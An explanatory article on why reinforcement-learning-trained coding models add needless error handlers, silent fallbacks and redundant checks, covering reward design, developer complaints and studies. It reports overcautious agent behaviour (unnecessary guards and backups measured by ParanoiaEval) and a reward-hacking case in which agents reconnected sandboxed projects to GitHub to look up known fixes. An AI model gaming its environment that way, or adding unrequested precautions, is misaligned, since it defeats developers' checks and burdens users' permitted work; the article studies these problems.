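# Over-defensive code and needless fallbacks from coding models trained by reinforcement learning

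## Exceptions, fallbacks and how coding models are trained

AI coding models are large language models that write and edit computer programs. Some answer a single request, while others work as agents that open files, run commands and change code over many steps. Many programmers complain that these models write over-defensive code, meaning code that guards against failures that cannot happen or hides failures that do. A common explanation is that the rewards developers use in training encourage such code.

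### When a line of code fails

When a program attempts an operation that is impossible to carry out, such as dividing by zero or opening a file that does not exist, the programming language raises an exception, a signal that the operation has failed. The program stops unless some code catches the exception. *Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of the official Python tutorial, shows this with the expression `10 * (1/0)`. Python halts and prints the type of the exception, `ZeroDivisionError`, and the place where it arose.

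Take a web service that reads from a settings file how many users may connect at once:

```python
limit = int(settings["max_connections"])
```

This line looks up an entry called `max_connections` and turns its text into a whole number. If the file has no such entry, Python raises a `KeyError`. If the entry reads "ten" where it should read "10", Python raises a `ValueError`. A programmer who expects the entry to be missing now and then can put the line inside a try/except (many other languages call it try/catch):

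```python
try:
    limit = int(settings["max_connections"])
except KeyError:
    limit = 10
```

Python first runs the line under `try`. If that works, Python skips the line under `except`. If a `KeyError` occurs, Python runs the line under `except` and continues with the rest of the program. Any other exception goes uncaught and stops the program. The 10 is a fallback, which is a substitute value or a simpler piece of code that the program uses when the intended one fails.

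Changing `except KeyError` to `except Exception` makes the handler catch almost everything, including the programmer's own mistakes. Suppose the programmer has typed `setings` for `settings`, so Python raises a `NameError`. `except KeyError` doesn't catch this error, and the programmer finds the typo on the first run. With `except Exception`, the handler catches it and sets the limit to 10 on every run, whatever the file contains. The Python tutorial advises extreme caution with catch-alls because they can easily "mask a real programming error".

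A failure of this sort, after which the program carries on as if nothing had gone wrong, is a silent failure. Shore (2004), in *Fail Fast*, a column for working programmers, used nearly the same example. A developer misspells the name of the connection setting in the file, and the code quietly returns 10. Everything seems fine until customers arrive and the service slows down for no visible reason, which could take days to trace. Shore's alternative is fail-fast code, which stops visibly as soon as an assumption it relies on is broken:

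```python
if "max_connections" not in settings:
    raise KeyError("max_connections not found in " + path)
```

Here `raise` deliberately triggers an exception. The developer reads the message and, according to Shore, fixes the problem in 30 seconds. The original one-line version already fails fast in Python because a missing entry stops the program, so the extra check only makes the message more helpful.

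Shore believes a program should never crash in front of customers, even if it is designed to fail fast. Shore's solution is a single handler at the top of the program that records any unexpected exception, alerts a person and, where it can, moves on to the next job. Catch-all handlers elsewhere stop this from working because they suppress exceptions before the top-level handler receives them. Shore also warns against checking everything, because a test for missing values after every assignment would clutter the code with useless checks.

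The case for checking is strongest at a system boundary, a point where data arrives from outside the program's control, such as user input or a reply from an external service. This line sits on one:

```python
x = int(input("Please enter a number: "))
```

When a program asks for a whole number, a user may type "seven", which causes a `ValueError` when Python tries to convert it. The example code in the Python tutorial catches the error, prints a message and asks again until the user enters a whole number. The example in OpenMV's *Handling errors*, part of the documentation for a programmable camera, uses a fallback that sets the number to 0. The fallback is shorter and harmless for some purposes, but the rest of the program can't distinguish a typed 0 from invalid input. The tutorial's loop also ensures that `x` is a whole number once the loop ends, so checking `x` again soon afterward is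 unnecessary.

### Learning from text, examples and preferences

A coding model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of existing writing and code, and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) defines the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Training raises that product. The formula has no term for correctness, so faulty code in the training data counts as much as sound code.

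*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how Alibaba trained one coding model. The team took a general language model and continued its pretraining on trillions of tokens, including code from GitHub in 370 programming languages. About 600 billion of the tokens came from whole projects, so that the model could learn how files depend on one another.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. The Qwen Team had a second model simulate a user and run the code in candidate examples, then discarded the examples whose code did not work.

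Developers also tune models on preferences. A person or another model compares answers to the same request and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those preferred. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate "reward model" learns to predict the raters' choices and then scores new answers. The Qwen Team sampled several answers to each request and had a judge model compare every possible pair against a checklist covering accuracy, usefulness and conversational style. The team then fine-tuned the model on the resulting rankings.

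Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and calls its reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Raters choose what looks better to them, and a reward model only approximates their judgments.

### Learning from tests

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program does the scoring. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) writes that models learn form from examples, taste from preferences, and judgment from a checking program. The method became standard fairly recently. In a review of the year excerpted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it the major new stage added to language model training in 2025.

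For code, the checking program is usually a set of unit tests. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. In each round of training, the model attempts a programming task several times, and the attempts differ because it picks its tokens partly by chance. The training system runs the tests on each attempt, converts the results into a score, and adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely.

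*Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) describes a small run in which the task was to write a C++ program that cleans up North American phone numbers. The program should return `2234567890` for `+1 (223) 456-7890`, but raise an exception for `2231567890`, because the three digits after the area code may not begin with 1. Twelve checks covered valid numbers, odd formatting and input the program should reject. The reward was the number of checks passed minus the number failed, divided by twelve. A perfect program therefore scored +1, one that passed ten checks scored +2/3, and one that passed none scored −1.

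In each round, the model made 32 attempts at each of eight versions of the task, one asking for a full solution and seven for a repair, for a total of 256 programs. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same prompt. For example, if a group has three programs that pass twelve, ten and six checks, their rewards are 1, 0.67 and 0, and the average is 0.56. The first two are 0.44 and 0.11 above the average, so training makes both more likely, the first more strongly. The third is 0.56 below, so training makes it less likely. GRPO also rescales these differences by the spread of scores in the group. If all the attempts score the same, every difference is zero and the group provides no training signal. For a related run on many tasks, Mishra and colleagues therefore used only tasks that the model had solved in one to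 three of four trials.

Commercial developers do this at a much larger scale. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent in about 120,000 environments, with tasks drawn from real GitHub issues (bug reports and requests that users file against a project). Nobody can write all the tests by hand at that scale. For part of its training, the Qwen Team had models write the unit tests too, and kept those on which independently generated solutions agreed most.

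### What a test score leaves out

In training, the grader is whatever assigns the score. It can be a set of tests, a person or another model. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the result, such as whether the tests pass, and not on how the code is written. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from unit tests as the common recipe for code models. It gives the simplest outcome reward as *r* = *T*(program), where *T* is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it does not. The phone-number reward is also an outcome reward, though it is more finely graded.

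The code that reads the connection limit could be written in three ways: as the bare line, with a handler that catches a missing entry, or with one that catches everything. If a test supplies a settings file in which the limit is 50, all three versions return 50 and score 1. The handlers never run, so they don't affect the reward. If the entry is missing from the file, the score depends on the result the test requires. The bare line fails if the test requires the default of 10, and both fallbacks fail if it requires an exception. The phone-number checks also penalise fallbacks, since a program that returned an empty string for a bad number would lose points. An outcome reward can therefore penalise a fallback only when a test triggers it and requires a different result.

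Such a reward does not depend on a program's length, unless the program becomes so slow that it runs out of time. Nor does it depend on clarity or on whether the program reports failures truthfully. A program that catches an upload error and prints "upload complete" gets full marks if no test makes the upload fail. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor's research team, 2026), which covers the coding model behind Cursor's code editor, describes applying the final reward to every token the model produced during an attempt. A line that did not help pass the tests therefore becomes more likely along with the lines that did, unless failing attempts contain it just as often.

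Code that passes its tests can still be quite bad in other ways. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving code from language models, begins by citing earlier studies that measured this. One found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 programs written by ChatGPT. In another, exploits succeeded against about half of the server programs that worked correctly.

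In their survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) identify two kinds of grader besides tests: measures of similarity to a reference solution, and learned evaluators, which can score qualities such as readability. Tests give the same result every time, whereas a learned evaluator's scores may drift as models change. Combining several graders is difficult because correctness, security, speed and readability can conflict, and training needs a single number.

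A rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring code, can grade qualities that tests miss. *CODESKILL* (2026), a training method for coding agents, breaks each criterion into yes/no questions, has a judge model answer them, and uses the share of questions the output satisfies as the reward. A rubric for error handling might include "Does each handler name the error it expects?" People can see how such a score was reached, but, as *Autorubric* (2026) points out, a program can't check it with certainty the way it can check whether code passes a unit test.

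Any grader is also open to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer meant the score to measure. A needless handler in a program that solves its task is a different problem, because the model did the work and the score just didn't penalize the clutter. The Qwen Team saw reward hacking while training its model on old GitHub bugs, whose fixes were already public. The team had removed the obvious routes to those fixes from each copy of a project, but as training went on, the agents learned to reconnect the copy to GitHub, or download the project's history again, and look up the fix. The team had to block any command that combined a link to the project with a tool for fetching it.

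## What developers complain about

Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known version of this complaint in two posts on X on 9 October. In the first, he called language models "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely the exception, and blamed their reinforcement learning. In the second, he showed a Python function that takes many precautions to divide *a* by *b*.

frontpage, a site that mirrors the programmers' forum Hacker News, has the discussion that followed, in which users picked the function apart. One of its checks returns infinity whenever *a* exceeds half the largest number Python can store, which is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Another returns "not a number" whenever *b* is closer to zero than about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Both checks spoil perfectly good divisions. Python can divide 10³⁰⁸ by 10 without trouble, but the function returns infinity. It returns no number at all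 for 1 divided by 10⁻¹⁷, although the answer is just 10¹⁷. One user noticed that the check on *b* also catches zero itself, so a division by zero can never occur further down.

Karpathy joined the thread to explain that the function was satire, and linked to the ChatGPT conversation that had produced it. An earlier version in that conversation failed at random on one division in a hundred, with the warning "This feels wrong." The function is therefore not evidence of how models write ordinary code, but many users replied that they saw milder versions in their own work all the time. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, said he hated code like this because it is harder to review and fills up with paths that have never run, any of which may do something strange.

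Karpathy described a real case later that month, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had just released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that show every step of building a small ChatGPT. Coding agents kept adding try-catch statements to it, as if he were building a product for customers. "I have a bunch of assumptions in my code, and it's okay," he told Patel. He didn't need the protection, and it made the code longer and more complicated.

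Besides the over-defensive code, Karpathy complained that the agents used outdated functions and kept trying to bring back a standard component that he had deliberately replaced with his own. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier post in which Karpathy called two leading agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, "net unhelpful" for the project. But by December 2025, according to Fortune (2026), he was handing about 80% of his coding to agents. He still complained about clutter in a later interview, quoted in the essay *The Productivity Tip*, where he called the code agents write "very bloaty".

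### Four kinds of defensive bloat

Defensive bloat is code or comments that make a program longer or harder to debug without protecting against any likely problem. Developers complain about four kinds: needless error handlers, silent fallbacks, redundant checks and obvious comments.

Developers complain about needless try/except blocks, which wrap code that can't realistically fail or whose failure should stop the program. One Hacker News user was tired of finding exceptions silently handled "six calls deep", far from any code that could do something useful about them. Another user writes scripts that move data between systems, and wants a script to crash if a required setting is missing. The agent's version checks for the setting, prints a message and returns `False`, so the next piece of code has to interpret `False`.

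Anyone reading a handler has to work out which failure its author had in mind, and `except Exception` gives no clue. Testing the handler means making the operation fail on purpose, which developers seldom do. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran the test suites of 44 open-source projects on code that agents had contributed. The tests missed 81% of the try-catch lines that agents had added in Python and 86% of those in Java, which supports Willison's worry about paths that never run. The Python tests missed most new code of any sort, including 63% of assignments, so handlers were tested only somewhat less than other code. The gap was much larger in Java, where the tests missed just 16% of assignments, but the Java figure for handlers rests on 43 lines. The study also didn't compare agents' code with human code.

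Silent fallbacks are worse, because they can make a test or an experiment measure the wrong thing. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes asking Codex to group the pages of a wiki by topic. A good way to do this is the Louvain method, which looks for clusters of pages that link mostly to each other. Goedecke writes that agents given such a task usually add a much simpler fallback, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, in case the first method fails. The program then produces groups either way, so a developer who doesn't read the code closely may never learn whether the Louvain method worked.

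Goedecke has seen the same habit in Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. When a request to an AI model fails, the agent's code returns a ready-made reply. When it can't fetch some data from an outside service, it fills in placeholder data. It also adds a keyword search as a fallback for a more sophisticated spam detector. In a finished product, these fallbacks are a nuisance, but a developer can delete them before submitting the change. They do more harm in prototyping, where people judge an idea by its results and rarely read every line. Suppose the Louvain method crashes on every run and the code falls back to alphabetical grouping. The developer benchmarks the alphabetical grouping, finds it poor and abandons the Louvain method without having tested it.

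Redundant checks test for something that an earlier line or the nature of the data has already settled. Users in the frontpage thread complained about code that checks the same value for null (no value) several times. One user had written a function of about 40 lines that matches digits to letters for the Major System, a memory technique. Copilot proposed guards to make the function "future proof", although the set of digits and the set of letters won't change.

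A redundant check for a missing value misleads the reader by suggesting that the value may be missing. It can also lead to more checks. Another user pointed out that returning `None` is no safer than raising an exception, because the caller then has to check for `None`. Each redundant check also adds a branch that no real input can reach, so testers either leave it untested or write a test for a situation that can't arise.

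Obvious comments repeat the code in English. One user's example is "Return the result" above the line `return result`. These comments don't affect tests and take only a moment to read, but they make useful comments harder to find, and they become false if someone changes the code without updating them. This is the mildest of the four complaints, and the same user came to see some value in these comments because agents seemed to make later changes more reliably with the comments in place.

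A few users in the thread thought heavy precautions were right for aircraft or medical software, or were simply what mature commercial code looks like. Users also disagreed about which models wrote overly defensive code. One constantly had to deal with it in Anthropic's Claude models but had never seen it in GPT-5.

### One lookup written three ways

Suppose an online shop keeps its prices in a database table named `items`, and an agent writes a function to look one up. The agent misspells the table as `itmes`:

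```python
def get_price(db, item_id):
    try:
        row = db.execute(
            "SELECT price FROM itmes WHERE id = %s", [item_id]
        ).fetchone()
        return row[0]
    except Exception:
        logging.warning("Could not read the price, using 0")
        return 0
```

The text in capitals and quotation marks is a database query for the price of one item. `fetchone()` returns the matching row, and `row[0]` is the first value in it. Because the table name is misspelt, every query fails, the handler catches the error, and the function returns 0. The product page, which called the function, treats the 0 as a price and displays "$0". The page can't treat 0 as an error instead, since the shop may have free items. The logged warning omits the one useful fact, that the table doesn't exist.

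The fail-fast version is the same function without the protection:

```python
def get_price(db, item_id):
    row = db.execute(
        "SELECT price FROM itmes WHERE id = %s", [item_id]
    ).fetchone()
    return row[0]
```

By convention, Python's database libraries raise a `ProgrammingError` for mistakes such as a missing table, and an `OperationalError` for problems such as a lost connection. Here the first query raises a `ProgrammingError` that names `itmes`. The page stops working, most likely on the developer's own machine the first time anyone opens it.

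One handler can still be justified. The database sits at a system boundary, connections do drop now and then, and the page has something sensible to do when that happens: it can show the product without its price. The handler therefore belongs in the code for the page, which calls the fail-fast `get_price`:

```python
def price_label(db, item_id):
    try:
        return f"${get_price(db, item_id)}"
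    except OperationalError:
        logging.exception("Price lookup failed")
        return "Price unavailable"
```

This handler catches only the expected error and records the details. The text it returns is also a fallback, but nobody could mistake it for a price. A misspelt table name still raises a `ProgrammingError`, which the handler doesn't catch.

| | Returns 0 on any error | Fail-fast | One justified handler |
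|---|---|---|---|
| Page, table name misspelt | Shows "$0" | Stops with an error naming `itmes` | Stops with an error naming `itmes` |
| Test that expects the page to show "$30" | Fails because "$0" is not "$30" | Fails with an error naming `itmes` | Fails with an error naming `itmes` |
| Test that only checks that the page loads | Passes | Fails with an error naming `itmes` | Fails with an error naming `itmes` |
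| Page, connection lost | Shows "$0" | Stops with an `OperationalError` | Shows "Price unavailable" |

The stricter test catches the bug in the first version, but its failure leads the developer to look for a wrong price when the fault is a wrong name. The looser test misses the bug. Fail-fast code doesn't always expose it either, because many tests replace the database with a stand-in that returns the same row for every query. Such a test passes with all three versions because nothing looks up the table.

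### How often models do it

Complaints and bug reports can't show how common a habit is, because people don't report code that gave them no trouble. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 harmful incidents among 16,586 GitHub issues filed by users of AI coding tools. They write that agents that couldn't complete a task often suppressed errors when they should have halted. But they don't count exception handlers, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident.

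*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with human code. It used a scanner with fixed rules to compare 955 files from agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project) with 955 human-written files, matched for language and size. The AI files failed the check for suppressed exceptions 263 times and the human files 185 times, so the AI files had 42% more failures. A smaller pilot with 300 files in each group found 61 and 43 failures, the same ratio. Across all the checks, the AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings each and the human files 0.242.

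The two groups had similar numbers of fallback failures, with 33 in the AI files and 35 in the human ones. This is weak evidence against Goedecke, because a scanner with fixed rules could easily miss an alphabetical grouping used in place of the Louvain method. The result on exceptions also has weaknesses. Parris designed the checks to find the kind of failure he expects from his theory of AI training, and he didn't match the files by type of software, although a web server needs to catch exceptions more often than a mathematics library does. The human files also had 185 failures, so programmers evidently make many of these mistakes too.

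*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) provides a larger but older set of data on comments. It measured the share of comment lines in code that five agents and human developers added to public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. In the median pull request, comments made up 7.6% of the added lines for Claude Code, 6.5% for Copilot and 4.2% for Cursor. The median was zero for Codex, Devin and the human developers. Heavy commenting was therefore typical of some agents, not all of them. Size may explain part of the gap, since small changes often need no comments, and the median pull request changed 495 lines for Claude Code and 52 for humans. Kraishan didn't assess whether the comments were obvious or useful.

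*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) looks at AI-written patches (sets of changes that fix a given problem) that worked but were longer than the human fix. Two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the causes of the extra length. They marked 20–30% of these patches as overly defensive and a similar share as over-documented. Wordy code, at around 60%, and changes beyond the task, at 50–65%, were much more common. By these labels, defensive code contributes to the length but is not the main cause, though the two models may tend to write the same kind of code they were judging.

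The best evidence on recent models comes from Microsoft and is more favourable to them. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) analysed 6,728 successful patches by 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, removed one block at a time and counted it as unneeded if the task's tests still passed. On average, 11% of the blocks of code in the agents' patches were unneeded, compared with about 14% in human developers' patches for the same problems. The agents changed more than twice as many lines in total, but most of their unnecessary additions were tests and documentation.

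Tests don't cover everything a developer cares about, so Goel and colleagues added a second measure. They had a model write small programs that compare how the software behaves with and without each unneeded block. If the developer's own fix behaved like the version with the block, they now counted the block as needed. This reversed the earlier result, with 7.5% of the agents' code blocks unneeded compared with only 3% of the developers'. Of the 3,559 unneeded blocks they examined in agents' patches, 45% changed the software in a way that the developer's fix did not, for example by swallowing an exception on an input close to the tested ones. Another 408 were idle guards and duplicate checks that made no difference. That is roughly one for every sixteen patches, much rarer than the constant nuisance users describe.

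But the method probably undercounts needless handlers. If an agent wraps a line the fix needs in a try/except, the handler and the line belong to the same block. Removing the block breaks the fix, so the method counts the handler as needed.

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents for over-caution with 200 pairs of programming tasks. The two tasks in each pair are identical except for one fact. In 50 of the pairs, that fact rules out a particular failure, such as when the language's type system already excludes invalid input. An agent that still adds a guard, fallback or check against that failure is doing unnecessary work. The fact is always a plain statement about the project or the task, never an instruction, so the agent has to draw the conclusion itself. Another model judged the results and agreed with human experts on 96.5% of a sample.

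Across eight models, agents took unnecessary precautions in 30% of the runs in which the failure was impossible. When Luo and colleagues removed or reversed the fact that ruled out the failure, agents took precautions in 39% of runs. The fact therefore made fairly little difference, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it made none. Rates of unnecessary precautions ranged from 12.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 48.7% for Claude Opus 5. The four Claude models averaged 28% and the four GPT models 32%, which suggests the problem isn't specific to Claude.

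Luo and colleagues also had 20 experienced developers rate work without knowing which model had done it. On tasks where the failure was impossible, the developers would have accepted unchanged 78% of the results that had no unnecessary precautions, but only 45% of the results that did. All the rated work passed its tests, so the developers were objecting to something the tests didn't measure. These rates don't carry over to everyday programming, because Luo and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt agents into over-caution, and some of the precautions were actions, such as making a backup, rather than code.

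The rate shows no clear trend from one generation to the next. On the same tasks, it rose from 12.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 23.3% for its successor, Sonnet 5, but fell from 42.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 28.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among newer models, 10% of Claude Opus 5.5's code blocks and 11% of GPT-6.1 Sol's were unneeded by the first measure in the Microsoft study, but Goel and colleagues don't say how many of those blocks were guards or handlers. Few counts exist overall, and nobody has separately counted needless handlers or silent fallbacks for the newest models.

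Recent complaints are also mixed. In *AI usage generates a fragile codebase*, Merz (2026) writes as a programmer who now generates all his code with AI. His list from November 2026 includes shallow tests and two or three helper functions where one would do. It doesn't mention needless error handlers, and he also worries about errors that go uncaught until a customer runs into them.

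## The view that rewards for passing tests cause it

The most common explanation for defensive bloat is that models learn it from the tests in reinforcement learning. The argument has four premises:

1. A program that crashes in training loses reward.
2. A handler or a fallback sometimes avoids that loss.
3. The extra code costs nothing.
4. Training amplifies whatever scores slightly better.

If all four are true, models will drift towards defensive code even though no developer wants it.

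### Where the argument comes from

Karpathy offered this explanation as a guess. In a post describing models as terrified of exceptions, he says he doesn't know what AI companies do to models during reinforcement learning, and jokingly petitions for "improved rewards in cases of exceptions". Goedecke also calls it a "best guess" that code with fallbacks succeeds more often in training, but says the cause could also be a hidden instruction or a deliberate choice. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gives the same explanation.

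A fuller version comes from a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, in *faul_sname's Shortform* (2023), a running thread of notes. The comment, from about spring 2025, compares two made-up programs that measure the distance from each point in a network to the nearest of several starting points. The first, in the style of the original GPT-4, is short and clear, but it crashes every time because its last line uses a variable that doesn't exist. The second, in the style of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, works. It also checks that every starting point and neighbour exists, and it has a branch for finding a shorter route to a point already visited. That branch can never run, because the search reaches points in order of distance.

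faul_sname explains the change by the conditions of training. Newer models must write code that works the first time, with no chance to debug it, so a bug costs them a lot while a redundant check costs them little or nothing. Another LessWrong user states as fact that nearly all models have learned to hide errors for this reason, but gives no data from a training run.

The second program adds checks, but it works only because it also corrects the last line. Rewards for passing tests easily explain why models stopped writing the broken line. To explain the checks too, one has to show that they sometimes earn reward, or that training makes them more common merely because they appear alongside code that does.

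"The first time" also needs qualifying for agents. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, describes training agents that work on a project over many steps and lose a little reward for finishing in too few. Such an agent can run its program, read the error and fix the bug before it hands in the work. A crash at that stage helps the agent find the bug, and a handler that hides the crash makes the bug harder to notice. The pressure to add handlers should therefore come mainly from failures that first appear in the final tests.

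### What crashes and extra code cost

Crashes lose reward, but under the usual scoring they lose no more than any other failure. The *RefineRL* paper (2026), which presents a method for training models on programming contests, describes pass-or-fail scoring as standard. Under that scoring, a crash and a wrong answer both get 0, so a fallback that turns a crash into a wrong answer gains no reward. Masud and colleagues also found that methods for training models to write code from a description use correctness as their basic reward. The Laguna agents get a reward of 1 or 0 based on the project's own tests.

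Some rewards score a crash lower than a wrong answer. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B to write fast programs in *RLPF*. Most of its programs failed at first, so they graded the failures: −0.05 for no usable program, 0 for one that doesn't compile, 0.05 for one that crashes and 0.10 for one that runs but gives a wrong answer. Correct programs get at least 0.15, and faster ones get more. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) also gives partial credit in steps, for valid syntax, running without errors and producing output. Under either scheme, a program that would have crashed scores higher if it catches the error and prints a default value, even though it still doesn't solve the problem.

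GRPO, the training method that Jing and colleagues used, can make the 0.05 difference in reward between a crash and a wrong answer matter as much as solving the task. Suppose that eight attempts at a task all fail, four by crashing and four with wrong answers. The average score is 0.075, and every attempt is 0.025 away from it. Standard GRPO divides these distances by the spread of the scores, which is also 0.025, so the wrong answers get +1 and the crashes get −1. Under a pass-or-fail reward, four correct programs and four failures would get the same +1 and −1. Training on the unsolved task therefore discourages crashing as strongly as it would encourage correct code if half the attempts were correct. Before training, only 11.1% of Qwen3-32B's programs for the test tasks were correct, so groups with no correct program were probably common.

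Published reward designs support the premise that extra code isn't penalized. The reward for the Laguna agents has no term for code quality. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers another coding agent, lists penalties for repeated text in the model's reasoning and final response, for garbled characters and for faulty tool calls. A judge model also scores how well the agent diagnoses the fault and checks its fix. These terms all concern the way the agent works, so it loses no reward for a needless handler in the finished code.

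There are small exceptions. Jing and colleagues reward speed, so a redundant check inside a loop that runs a million times could lower the score, though one outside the loop would hardly matter. The Laguna team subtracts 0.05 from any step in which a tool call ends in an error, which could have the opposite effect. The team aimed this penalty at malformed calls, but if a crash in the agent's own test script also counted as a tool error, the penalty would directly discourage fail-fast scripts.

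### When a fallback pays

The weakest premise is that handlers and fallbacks keep the model from losing reward. Code that substitutes a wrong value usually fails the test, just as code that crashes does. In the price lookup described earlier, a test that expects "$30" fails whether the page crashes or shows "$0". A fallback raises the score only under special conditions.

One is that the operation fails at a step whose result no test checks. Suppose an agent writes code that saves an order and then emails a receipt:

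```python
save_order(order)
try:
    send_receipt(order)
except Exception:
    pass
```

In Python, `pass` does nothing. If the training environment has no mail server, `send_receipt` fails every time. A test that only checks for the saved order passes with the handler but may fail without it, because the exception stops the program. The same happens if `send_receipt` has a bug, and then the reward goes to a program that never sends a receipt.

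Model developers filter out some loose tests. The Laguna team built training tasks from about 236,000 changes to public projects and kept 30,000 to 60,000 of them. For each task kept, the original developer's solution had to pass the tests and an empty solution had to fail them. This filter removes tests that don't check the change at all, but not tests that check only part of it, such as one that checks for the order but not the receipt.

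A fallback also earns reward when its default value happens to be the expected answer. If a function that counts a customer's unpaid bills returns 0 whenever something goes wrong, it passes every test in which the customer has none. Zero, an empty list and "not found" are common right answers for unusual input, and hidden tests often use unusual input. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes written instructions for defensive coding that tell the agent to expect hidden tests with empty, missing, extreme and malformed values. It is right to reward a guard that handles an empty list correctly, but there is a problem if the model learns to add the guard everywhere, including where the list can't be empty.

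The training environment may also be unreliable, or lack a package that the program needs. Goedecke gives the example of a program that groups wiki pages with the Louvain method. If the library containing that method weren't installed, the program would crash without a fallback. With a fallback to alphabetical grouping, it would still return groups, and would pass a test that only checked that every page belonged to one. Training would then reward the kind of fallback that ruins Goedecke's experiments.

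Training environments can be unreliable. The KAT-Coder team sampled early training attempts and found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated system in which the agent works. Full disks caused timeouts that spoiled 6–7% of attempts, and wrong system settings produced false test results in 6–7% of samples. Repairs brought the overall error rate below 2%. But an error handler in the agent's code can't fix most of these faults, because it can't free up a disk or correct the grader. A fallback can earn a reward only when the program itself runs into the fault, such as a missing package or a service that doesn't respond.

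Such faults are routine in some fields. *CaP-X* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write code to control robots, includes a program that calls a function to find where to grip a cube. The function returned an unusable position, and the program had no fallback. On the next attempt, the model added one for that failure. Programs that combined the work of several models tended to have fallbacks from the start. A model trained on such tasks would have good reason to add fallbacks, but the habit would be a nuisance in a program that only adds up numbers.

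The last condition is that the reward gives partial credit for each test passed. Suppose a program loads an optional component when it starts, and only the last two of its ten tests use that component. If loading fails, a version without an error handler stops and fails all ten tests, while a version with a handler around the loading step passes the first eight. A pass-or-fail reward gives both versions 0, but a reward with partial credit scores the second one higher. *RefineRL* compares the standard reward with two alternatives, the share of tests passed before the first failure and the square of that share. By default, Mishra and colleagues score a program that fails any test at 0.6 times the share of tests it passes.

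| Reward | Plain program, passes none | With handler, passes first eight of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0 | 0 |
| Share passed before first failure | 0 | 0.80 |
| Square of that share | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 × share passed (Mishra and colleagues) | 0 | 0.48 |
| Graded failures (Jing and colleagues) | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The KAT-Coder team also gives failed attempts credit for the tests they pass. Credit per test doesn't reward adding a fallback if each test runs separately and the failure affects only one of them, because that test fails with or without the fallback.

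Defensive code can also lose reward. Some tests require an exception, such as the phone-number tests, which a program fails if it accepts a bad number. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* instructs the agent to decide whether the right response is an error, a documented default or no action, and warns that a check that rejects valid input is a new bug. Karpathy's division function would fail any test of the valid divisions it gets wrong. Whether defensive code scores better overall depends on the mix of tasks and tests, and its advantage could easily be small or negative.

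### How training could amplify a small advantage

Experiments on mathematics problems show that reinforcement learning can quickly make a minority style dominant. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on worked problems in several recognisable formats, some in code and some in plain English. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One model began with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in another, more accurate one. Within one pass over the training problems, it was writing mostly in the more accurate format.

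In most of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the model came to favor the more accurate format. But when they doubled the amount of the less accurate format in the pretraining data, the model started from a similar split and moved almost entirely to that format, and its accuracy fell. They call this a failure of the method, but it shows that a style can take over without being the best one.

Another result from the same work may be more relevant to redundant checks and comments. A model pretrained only on one format became steadily more uniform during reinforcement learning, even in its choice of quotation marks around docstrings (the descriptions at the top of functions), which can't affect the answer. Features that don't increase the reward can evidently spread too, perhaps because they occur together with features that do. This view could explain obvious comments only in that way, since comments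 never run and so can't prevent a crash.

The shifts can be abrupt. In *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one style of answer, marked by the word "Wait", disappeared between steps 20 and 40 of training as the scores came to favor other styles. In another run, a style of short answers levelled off at about 20%, so the favored style doesn't always replace the others completely.

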